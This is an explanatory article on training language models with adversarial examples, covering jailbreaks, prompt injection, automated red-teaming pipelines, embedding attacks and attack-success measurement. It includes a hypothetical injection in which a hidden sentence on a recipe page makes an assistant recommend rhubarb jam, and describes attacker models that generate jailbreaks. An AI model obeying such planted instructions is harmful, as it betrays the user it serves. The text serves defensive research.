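# Adding Adversarial Examples to Pretraining and Fine-Tuning Data

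## What does it mean to train on adversarial examples?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train these models to be useful and to refuse certain requests, but people keep finding inputs that defeat the training. An adversarial example is an input that someone chose or built to make a model behave in a way its developer does not want. Adversarial training adds such inputs to the training data, each paired with the behaviour the developer wanted, in the hope that the model will handle them and similar inputs correctly.

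Training on adversarial examples began in image recognition more than a decade ago. With language models, people or other models look for failures, which is known as red-teaming. The developer then adds the failures to the training data, retrains the model, tests it and releases it. This process repeats, and each pass is a curation cycle. How much a cycle can change the model depends partly on the stage of training at which the developer adds the examples.

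### The stages of training

Pretraining gives a model its command of language and most of its knowledge. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The training text is huge and consists largely of web pages, academic papers and computer code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the process because the data and code for every stage of the model family were released with it. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two shorter stages on more selective text. For the version with 32 billion parameters, all three stages together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Because the process takes so much computing, developers normally do it once per model, so anything testers discover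 about the finished model comes too late to change its own pretraining data.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of examples. Each one pairs an input, such as a question, with a written target response, and the model learns to reproduce the response. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), one of several projects that reused the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for this stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens for everything after the base model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Fine-tuning at this size is easy to repeat. The Olmo team ran it four times in parallel, over 36 hours, to compare learning rates.

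In preference training, a person or a model judges two or more responses to the same input, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a separate reward model, which learns to predict these judgements and then scores the language model's output. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains on the pairs of responses directly. The Olmo 3 recipe has about 150,000 such pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described six rounds of fine-tuning and preference training, with fresh data in each. Annotators held conversations with the newest models, compared responses from two of them at every turn, rated how strongly they preferred one, and could edit the preferred response to improve it. The preference stage relied mainly on the latest batches, because those best matched what the model was currently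 producing.

"Repeating" a stage can mean rerunning it on the same data to compare settings, as in the Olmo reruns, or running it again with new data about the current model, as in the Llama rounds. Only the second lets developers train the model on newly discovered failures.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an adversarial example meant to obtain content the model should refuse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attacker is typically the user. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to redirect the model from the user's task. The attacker is usually someone other than the user, who may not know the instruction is there.

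Usage of these terms varies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to obtain content that safety training rules out. It defines an injection by its mechanism, in which attacker text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate instructions it should trust from text it should only read. Under this wider definition, a user can also commit an injection by typing something that overrides the application's rules, which researchers call direct prompt injection.

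The distinction matters for training because it determines the target response. For a jailbreak, the target is a refusal, because there is no legitimate task beneath the disguise. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a request whose objective lies outside a set of allowed objectives, and says the model should refuse it in any context.

A model that encounters a prompt injection should ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's task, perhaps with a warning. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the request is permitted, and a sentence that a stranger hid in the page doesn't change what the user wanted. Refusing would fail the user and let the stranger easily make any page useless to an AI assistant. A developer who paired every attack in the data with a refusal would teach the model to abandon ordinary work whenever someone tampered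 with a document.

### From misread images to a min-max objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it misclassify them. The changes were hardly visible. The network labelled every image in one altered set an ostrich. Networks with other designs also misclassified many of the altered images, as did networks trained on an entirely separate set of images, so the problem was not specific to one training run.

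As a remedy, the same researchers added adversarial examples to the training set of a small network for reading handwritten digits, continually replacing some of them with new ones. The network's error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a standard penalty on large parameters. But searching for each example was too slow for large-scale training.

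In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search with one calculation. For every pixel, the gradient of the network's loss shows whether a brighter or darker value would make the answer worse, and their method shifts all pixels by the same small amount in the harmful direction. They weighted clean and altered digits equally in training and kept recomputing the altered ones against the current network. Error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two versions of random noise instead left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%, so the benefit came from choosing harmful changes rather than from added variety.

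Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the whole practice as one objective:

$$\underbrace{\min_{\theta}}_{\text{developer}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\underbrace{\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}}_{\text{attacker}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The loss $L$ increases as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ to the image, which typically means that no pixel moves by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with a permitted change. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the developer chooses the parameters that minimize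 this average.

This objective is attractive because if the loss stays small even at the maximum, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the network. In practice nobody can be certain of having found the maximum, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by repeating the gradient step many times. On handwritten digits, their network still classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. Adversarial images are still a problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) returns to them twelve years after their discovery.

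Every part of the formula is harder to apply to language. A pixel's value can change very slightly, but text is discrete, so there is no equally small change from one word to another. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, names this as a main obstacle to applying the framework to text. The set $\mathcal{S}$ is an even bigger problem, because an attack on a language model may be a story, a translation or a long conversation, and nobody has defined a set that includes them all. The correct output $y$ is also harder to specify. A slightly altered image of a panda is still labeled a panda, but the correct response to an altered request may be to refuse or to complete the task.

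### Stored failures and regenerated attacks

In the min-max objective the attack depends on $\theta$. Whenever the parameters change, the search for the worst case starts again, and the training examples change with the model. A developer can also do something much simpler, which is to keep a fixed collection of past failures $a_1,\dots,a_n$ with target responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and minimise their average loss alongside the loss on ordinary data:

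$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, a_i,\, y_i)$$

Training on stored attacks has no inner maximization, so the attacks stay the same as the model changes. Procedures with and without this step both count as adversarial training, but they fail in different ways.

A fixed collection of adversarial examples will miss some attacks. Each attack in it once worked against some model, usually an older one. Training may bring the loss on all of them close to zero while an approach that no tester thought of still works as well as before, and the training metrics won't show this. However, people can read a stored collection, correct it and reuse it for the next model.

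Regenerating attacks during training keeps them matched to the current model, but they are still limited by the method that produces them. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with large permitted changes, the networks overfitted, learning the quirks of those particular examples, and showed no robustness against the multi-step attack. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have missed the problem. Regeneration also takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, the multi-step method took seven attack steps per image, each with its own gradient calculation, before the network could train on it.

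Many methods fall between the two, including the partly refreshed pool of 2013 and curation cycles, in which testers attack the current model and the developer stores what they find for the next round of training.

### One failure on its way into the data

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a bread recipe. The page's owner has hidden a sentence there telling any AI system to recommend rhubarb jam, and the assistant's summary ends by recommending it. A tester notices and saves the complete input (the request and the page, including the hidden sentence), the faulty summary and the model version. She then runs the same input twenty times, and seven of the summaries recommend the jam, so the failure is real but intermittent.

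Next, someone has to write the response the model should have given. Because this example is an injection, the target is a plain summary of the recipe, with no jam and no refusal. Supervised fine-tuning needs only the input and this target response. Preference training also needs a rejected response, and the tester already has the summary that praised the jam.

A single record would teach the model little beyond this one page, so the developer writes variants that use the same attack technique but change the wording, the product and the position of the hidden sentence. She also adds some honest pages where the recipe does call for jam, because otherwise the model might learn to leave jam out of every summary. She keeps a few variants, called held-out attacks, out of the training data and uses them only for testing. If the retrained model passes on all of them, that is good evidence that it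 can handle hidden sentences in recipe pages, much weaker evidence that it can handle an instruction in a calendar invitation, and almost no evidence about jailbreaks.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, on which the model fails. When jam appears in seven of twenty summaries, the rate is 35% per attempt. Published rates often have a different denominator. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate in jailbreak research is really a share of goals. A goal is one forbidden request, and many studies count it as a success if any one of several attempts gets through.

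The number of attempts then does a great deal of the work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{K}$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. A developer who cuts the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1% has therefore made the model ten times harder to break in one attempt, but has only reduced the success rate over 90 attempts from nearly 100% to about 60%. A reader who sees only one of these comparisons will badly misjudge the defence.

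Comparing success rates with different denominators has misled researchers too. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of goals and a rival on 31%. The first attack had 392 responses per goal to choose from, while the rival had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap could not show which attack was better.

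The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, using three small models, two of them from 2023. The attacks succeeded on 96.0% of goals when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but on 2.7% when a language model scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. Results from such small models are weak evidence about today's systems, but the same mistake in judging could inflate the measured success rate for any of them.

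The value of adversarial training depends on two questions. The first is whether collecting failures over many cycles improves a model enough, compared with a single round of preference training, to be worth the effort. Preference training on ordinary comparisons already teaches a model a good deal about what to refuse and whose instructions to follow. The second question is why a coverage gap, the set of working attacks that the data does not yet represent, can remain even after a developer trains on every known failure. The remaining risk includes failures on attacks in the data, which more training can reduce, and failures on attacks missing from it.

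## How are failure cases collected and added to the data?

A tester can turn one failure into training data by hand, but developers use a pipeline to handle tens of thousands. They find inputs that break the model, confirm the failures, remove near-duplicates and attach a target response to each one. They then add harmless inputs that look similar, decide what share of the training mixture the new examples should make up, train the model, and test it on held-out attacks. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) automates the whole pipeline and uses a language model to propose the training recipes. Two older projects, MART and WildTeaming, used models that are now obsolete, but their experiments show what many of the steps contribute.

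### Where the failures come from

Hiring people to attack a model is slow and expensive. According to *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic used more than 100 crowdworkers to build a set of 42,000 red-teaming prompts, and Meta's red teams for Llama 2-Chat involved over 350 people, who produced 14 batches of prompts in several months. Human red teams also rarely cover every language and format that a model supports. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, tested models with automated conversations in several languages. The non-English conversations exposed up to 195% more vulnerabilities than the usual test with a single English message.

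Logs of real use contain attacks by people who were not hired or instructed to attack the model. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a search through two public collections of chatbot conversations. The researchers took conversations that an automatic moderation tool had flagged, sent each prompt to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 attack techniques. GPT-4 then labelled the full set and proposed techniques missing from the list, which produced 105,438 instances of techniques in 5,688 distinct clusters. Prompts from the logs combined 6.26 techniques on average, compared with 1.77 in a sample of Anthropic's public safety data. But logs contain only attacks that users have already tried, and this collection leaves out any that the moderation tool missed.

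Attacker models can produce attacks on demand, but they tend to produce similar ones. WildTeaming used a model to rewrite plain harmful requests with randomly chosen techniques from the logs. The researchers compared it with PAIR, an earlier method in which a model repeatedly revises an attack based on the target's replies. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and PAIR on 78.6%. The gap was wider when the researchers looked for several different attacks on the same request, which matters for training data because five rewordings of one attack teach a model little more than one does. Given 30 attempts to find a set number of distinct successful attacks, WildTeaming reached the goal 60.1% of the time and PAIR 44.9%, averaged over goals of one to five attacks.

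### Training an attacker and a target in turn

In MART, Ge and colleagues started an attacker and a target from the same 65-billion-parameter model. They used about 1,700 human-written prompts to teach the attacker to turn one malicious prompt into another of the same kind. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts, the target answered them, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew an unsafe answer became training data for the attacker. If an answer was both safe and helpful, the prompt and the answer became training data for the target.

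With this sorting, if the target answers each prompt only once, prompts that draw an unsafe answer go to the attacker and never enter the target's training data, so the target trains only on attacks it has already handled. Two changes the researchers made to get more data partly correct this. In the first round they also generated answers under an added safety instruction, and in the last round they sampled several answers per prompt. A prompt that had drawn an unsafe answer could then still supply a safe one.

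The results below give the share of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts by the same human writers | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public red-teaming prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

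In round 2 the attacker's success rate rose slightly even though the target was improving on both fixed tests, which suggests that the attacker had adapted. By round 4 only about a tenth of its prompts worked, too few for another round, so the researchers stopped. They expected further progress to require attacks from outside the loop, such as human red-teaming.

The same reward model selected the training data and graded the outcome, and it seems to have overstated the gain. Its scores showed an 85% reduction in unsafe answers to the held-out prompts, while human annotators found a 54% reduction, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

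### Confirming failures and removing duplicates

Zheng and colleagues keep an attack only if the current model gave an unsafe answer to it. Without this check, a developer also trains the model on attacks it already resists.

Automatic rewriting can also remove a request's harmful intent. If the developer then pairs the rewritten request with a refusal, the model learns to refuse something harmless. *WildTeaming* filtered out such cases with two classifiers, one for attacks that had drifted off topic and one for attacks that had become low-risk. The classifiers also cut the average number of attempts per successful attack from 3.64 to 2.46. Filtering can remove much of a collection. *MTSA* (2025), which extends MART's approach to multi-turn conversations, kept 2,073 of 3,740 attack goals.

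WildJailbreak, the training set produced with WildTeaming, has only part of this protection. Its attacks passed both classifiers, but they did not have to break any particular model, so the models later trained on them could probably already resist some of them.

Popular attacks circulate in many copies. If a developer keeps every copy, the model trains on the most popular technique far more often than the others. Near-copies can also end up in both the training data and the test data, which makes the test too easy. Matching the wording catches only some of them, since one technique can appear in very different words. WildTeaming therefore used GPT-4 to write a definition of each technique, then clustered the definitions. It ignored the names because techniques with very different names often had the same definition.

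### Writing the target response

The best training target is sometimes a helpful answer rather than a curt refusal. In one of MART's examples, a user asks what questions people who wanted to skip paying tax would ask their accountant. The answer that qualified for training explained that skipping taxes is illegal, then listed questions about legal ways to save. In another example, the model rightly rejected a hateful stereotype and refused to help. The filter excluded that answer because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness, despite scoring 0.91 for safety.

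Fine-tuning on safety data with poor target responses can make a model less safe than using no safety data. WildTeaming found replies in an existing instruction dataset that opened with a refusal and then complied, so it removed all refusals from that dataset. It also tried adding older public safety data, much of it built for preference training, with the preferred response in each pair as the fine-tuning target. The resulting model answered 66.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 59.1% for a model trained with no safety data. The paper suggests this is probably because a preferred response only has to be better than the rejected one, and may still be a poor answer.

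Preference data can also teach unsafe behavior. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines how preference training taught OLMo 2, an earlier open model in the Olmo family, to comply with some harmful requests. The responses in OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs came from a pool of 20 models. GPT-4o graded the responses against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the preferred one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. A high grade does not guarantee that a response is safe. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that the data released with Olmo 3 also contains examples that teach models to comply with unsafe requests.

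*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after successive training stages. On one benchmark, the share of unsafe answers was 39.0% after pretraining and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning of the chat version. The share rose during direct preference optimisation, and later reinforcement learning lowered it only to 3.9%. Because the stages differ in both data and objective, we cannot tell from these figures whether bad preference pairs caused the rise.

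A developer can instead build the pairs from the current model's own answers, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes. The model answers each harmful prompt three times. If it produces both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two become a preference pair. Each pair corrects an inconsistency in the current model, which pairs drawn from 20 other models may not do.

### Harmless look-alikes and the four parts of WildJailbreak

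A model that sees role-play and elaborate framing only in attacks may learn to refuse anything written that way. WildJailbreak addresses this with four kinds of example, 262,000 in all:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests, each with a refusal
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that mention sensitive subjects or share keywords with harmful ones, each with a helpful answer
- 82,728 adversarial harmful requests, which disguise the plain harmful ones with two to seven techniques and reuse their refusals
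- 78,706 adversarial harmless requests, which have the style of a jailbreak but a harmless purpose, each with a helpful answer

One adversarial harmless request uses role-play and coded language to ask why left-handed people might face discrimination at work. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses.

To find out what each of the four parts does, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions plus different combinations of them. The first two result columns show the attack success rate per request, and the last shows the over-refusal rate.

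| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Adversarial harmful requests answered | Adversarial harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful parts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain parts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial parts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model resisted disguised attacks best, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled them. Its refusal rate on plain harmless requests rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. When trained only on plain examples, the model still answered most disguised attacks, and when trained only on disguised examples, it answered a fifth of the undisguised harmful requests.

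The harmless examples also seem to have helped against attacks from other sources. On a separate set of human-written jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 14.0% with all four parts and 36.7% with only the harmful parts. The 1.7% in the table is more favorable because those test prompts came from the same generator as the training data.

Sentence length can mislead a model in the same way role-play can. *How I Aligned Your Model* added harmless one-sentence tasks beginning with words such as "Write" or "Explain". Without them, the safety data would have paired short task requests almost only with refusals.

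### Choosing the share of the mixture

A model trained on too few safety examples stays easy to break, but too many may cause it to lose other skills. WildTeaming mixed different amounts of WildJailbreak with 150,000 general examples. As few as 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless requests correctly. In the main experiment, 200,000 of the 500,000 examples (40%) were safety data.

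Olmo 3 uses a far smaller share. To fine-tune their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took 41,100 prompts from WildJailbreak and nearly 49,000 more from two other public safety collections, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot. Together these make up about 4% of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples. The team discarded the old GPT-3.5 responses and generated new ones with DeepSeek R1, a newer model that writes out its reasoning. A prompt collection can therefore remain useful after its responses are outdated. *How I Aligned Your Model* instead replaces the WildGuardMix rows in Olmo's data with its own multilingual examples.

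For repeated curation cycles, Zheng and colleagues divide the mixture into three shares:

$$\lambda_{\text{current}}+\lambda_{\text{replay}}+\lambda_{\text{general}}=1$$

The first share contains examples built from newly found attacks. The second replays examples from earlier safety training so that the model doesn't forget old defences while it learns new ones. The third consists of ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems. The first trials use only new attacks. If the model becomes worse at following instructions, the system raises the share of ordinary tasks or trains more gently.

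### Training and testing on held-out attacks

Full training runs are expensive, so Zheng and colleagues first compare recipes in small trials. The best ones go on to full-scale training, where each resulting model $M_{\text{new}}$ has to meet three conditions before it can replace the current model $M_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{ASR}(M_{\text{new}})&<\mathrm{ASR}(M_t)\\ \mathrm{BC}(M_{\text{new}})&\ge \mathrm{BC}(M_0)-\epsilon\\ \mathrm{IF}(M_{\text{new}})&\ge \mathrm{IF}(M_0)-\epsilon\end{aligned}$$

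ASR is the attack success rate per request, BC is the share of harmless requests that the model fully answers, and IF is its score for following instructions. The tolerance $\epsilon$ limits the loss relative to the original model $M_0$. If the limit were relative to the previous round's model, small permitted losses could add up to a large one over several rounds. The four models in the study went through one to three successful rounds before a round in which no candidate passed.

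Zheng and colleagues needed a separate final test because both the attacks used for these decisions and the requests behind the training attacks came from WildJailbreak. On WildJailbreak's own test prompts, the final models had attack success rates between 0.35% and 2.60%. Those figures alone would have made the problem look almost solved, but the models did much worse against X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack that the researchers had kept out of training. X-Teaming's average success rate per harmful goal still fell substantially, from 86.01% to 31.45%, compared with 56.69% for GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of four leading models in the comparison.

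Datasets with different names can still overlap. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) notes that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both draw on the same chat logs, so training on one may inflate scores on the other. To check this, the researchers tested on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared little wording with WildGuardMix and used techniques absent from it. Performance dropped modestly, so the overlap explained only part of the original score. Leaks can be much worse. When Ettinger and colleagues screened the data for the second stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, they found complete test sets from general benchmarks inside public datasets.

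### Adding curated text to a customer's fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can undo the developer's work after release if a customer's data contains harmful examples. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Data to Defense*, call this attack jailbreaking, although the attacker tampers with training data instead of writing a prompt. Their defence uses GPT-4o to rewrite ordinary questions and answers with cautious, safety-related language, drawing on more than 500 words and phrases, so it needs no collected attacks. The method selects the rewrites with the highest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, on the theory that unexpected text teaches the model more. It discards any rewrite whose helpfulness score has dropped by more than 10%.

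In the main experiment, harmful examples made up 10% of the customer's data and curated text another 5%. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B gave safe responses to 15.2% of harmful requests after training on explicitly harmful instructions. Training on curated text before the customer's fine-tuning raised this to 44.6%. Mixing the curated text into the fine-tuning raised it to 83.6%, adding it afterwards to 91.7%, and using it at all three points to 99.2%. Later training seems to override earlier training, which gives an advantage to whoever trains the model last.

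The evidence for the rewriting method itself is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the customer's data already gave 82.7%, almost the same as mixing in curated text at that point. On Mistral-7B, the ordinary examples did better than curated text, with 84.5% compared with 72.2%. Curated text made Llama-3-8B somewhat more helpful. Liu and colleagues did not test whether curated text protects against jailbreaks written as prompts.

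### Perturbing embeddings instead of searching for attack text

An earlier method, R2D2, searched for new attack text during training, and each attack took thousands of passes through the network. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) avoided the search by attacking the model's internal representation of the prompt.

A language model converts every token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Unlike words, embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient method from image recognition works on them. The attack shifts each embedding slightly, up to a fixed limit, in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely. The shifted embeddings need not correspond to any real words. After ten such steps, the model trains on the result with a loss in two parts:

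$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\Big]}_{\text{robustness}}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\Big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

In the robustness part, $x$ is a harmful request, $\delta$ is the shift in its embeddings, $y$ is a refusal and $\hat y$ is the harmful answer. $f_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer. Training makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely while the model is under attack. The usefulness part trains on ordinary conversations $\mathcal{D}_u$, because otherwise the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. A second version drops the ordinary conversations and uses a preference loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

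The new method computed an attack in 20 passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Over the whole training run, R2D2 used about 165.6 million passes, 299 times as many as the 552,960 used by the preference version of the new method. The training also protected models against attacks written in real text. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 40% of harmful goals after R2D2 and on 10% after the first version of the new method. Another model fine-tuned the same way without shifting the embeddings became no more robust, so the benefit came from the embedding attack. The researchers tested only 40 goals and models of at most 7 billion parameters. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues were still training on attack text.

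Narrow data remains a problem even when attacks take less compute. Xhonneux and colleagues still needed a set of harmful requests, and theirs were mostly commands such as "Tell me". When they chatted with their own models and with the R2D2 model, they noticed that whether a model refused often depended on how the request was phrased. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the user asked politely. It also answered a harmful request after someone rephrased it as a polite question.

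## Do rounds of human attack produce better training data?

Five studies between 2019 and 2022 tested whether a model learns more from examples written by people trying to fool it than from examples written by people who were not. They kept the training sets the same size, or nearly so, because more data alone often improves a model.

The models in these studies were small by today's standards. They sorted text into categories or picked an answer out of a passage, so the figures do not carry over to an assistant that writes its own replies. The studies are still useful because they varied the data collection method and held most other things constant.

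### Training a filter on the messages it missed

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier that recognised offensive comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would mark as safe. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected 1,000 of these messages and retrained the classifier on them. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. For comparison, workers wrote another 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

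Workers who were trying to fool the classifier avoided obvious insults. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of the ordinary ones contained profanity, compared with none of the first-round attacks. The attacks used figurative language more often (19% compared with 11%), as well as negation (23% compared with 12%).

The results below are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and it is low if either share is low.

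| Test messages | Original classifier | With 3,000 ordinary messages | With 3,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original classifier scored zero on every attack because the researchers kept only messages that fooled it. Training on ordinary data helped a lot against the first round of attacks but much less against the third. The classifier trained on attacks did better on all three rounds but scored about four points lower on both tests of ordinary messages.

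Those test attacks came from the same collection as the training attacks, which favours the classifier trained on them. In a harder test, workers attacked the classifiers live and could earn up to five points for fooling them, with two attempts per point. They averaged 4.56 points in round 1, 2.56 in round 2 and 1.60 in round 3. But nobody attacked the classifiers trained on ordinary data, so it is unclear how much of this decline would have occurred with the same number of ordinary training messages.

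Dinan and colleagues then let workers attack the final classifier with replies inside a conversation, and the average score rose again to 2.89. A remark such as "reading the menu doesnt count" is an insult only as a reply to someone who has just said they love reading. Three rounds of isolated messages had not prepared the classifier for attacks that depended on context.

### Does one round prepare a model for the next?

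*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) ran three much larger rounds on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One passage describes a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby pitch. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither". Other workers checked the labels of the examples that fooled the model.

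The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. To test the effect of their quality apart from their number, the researchers took 943,000 ordinary examples and replaced some of them with the adversarial ones, keeping the total the same. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, after training on each version. Guessing would score 33% on the three adversarial tests.

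| Test examples | Ordinary data only | Some replaced by adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 73.3% |
| Round 2 | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Round 3 | 31.1% | 40.5% |
| SNLI, an ordinary benchmark | 93.2% | 93.3% |

Accuracy was also nearly identical on a second ordinary benchmark, probably in part because roughly five-sixths of the training data was still ordinary.

Training on about 62,000 examples from the first two rounds of attacks did little to prepare BERT, an older model, for the third. BERT scored 28.8% on the third round's test after ordinary training and 33.4% after those examples were added, which is no better than guessing. Adding the third round's own training examples raised its score to 46.1%. Part of the difficulty was that the third round introduced news, fiction and other new kinds of text. BERT is better evidence here than RoBERTa because workers attacked it only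 in the first round. They attacked versions of RoBERTa in the second and third rounds, and the test sets contain only examples that fooled the model under attack, so RoBERTa's scores can't show whether earlier rounds helped.

Workers had to try harder in later rounds. They averaged 3.4 attempts per passage in round 1 and 6.4 in round 2, while the share of examples that produced a confirmed failure fell from 18.3% to 8.1%. However, Nie and colleagues switched from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa between those rounds and raised the limit on attempts from five to ten, so better training data cannot explain all of the change. The comparison between rounds 2 and 3 is fairer, at least on Wikipedia passages, because workers attacked RoBERTa both times. The failure rate on those passages fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%.

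### Better on attacks, worse on ordinary questions

These experiments left open how adversarial data affects a model on unfamiliar material that nobody designed to fool it. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an experiment that took seven months and cost about $50,000. Workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, to try to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. All workers received the same base pay, and those trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong.

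The researchers then built training sets of the same size, with the same number of questions per passage. One set contained 11,300 questions, all of which had fooled BERT. They tested the results on an older set of questions that other researchers had collected by attacking RoBERTa. A RoBERTa model trained on the questions that fooled BERT answered 21.9% exactly right, compared with 12.8% for a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary questions.

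On twelve public question sets from other sources, however, ordinary training questions mostly produced better results. BERT did significantly better with them on nine of the twelve, and by more than ten percentage points on six. On BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions, it answered 35.1% exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. DROP was an exception. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it with the adversarial questions and 24.4% with ordinary ones. The workers who wrote DROP's questions had also been required to defeat a model.

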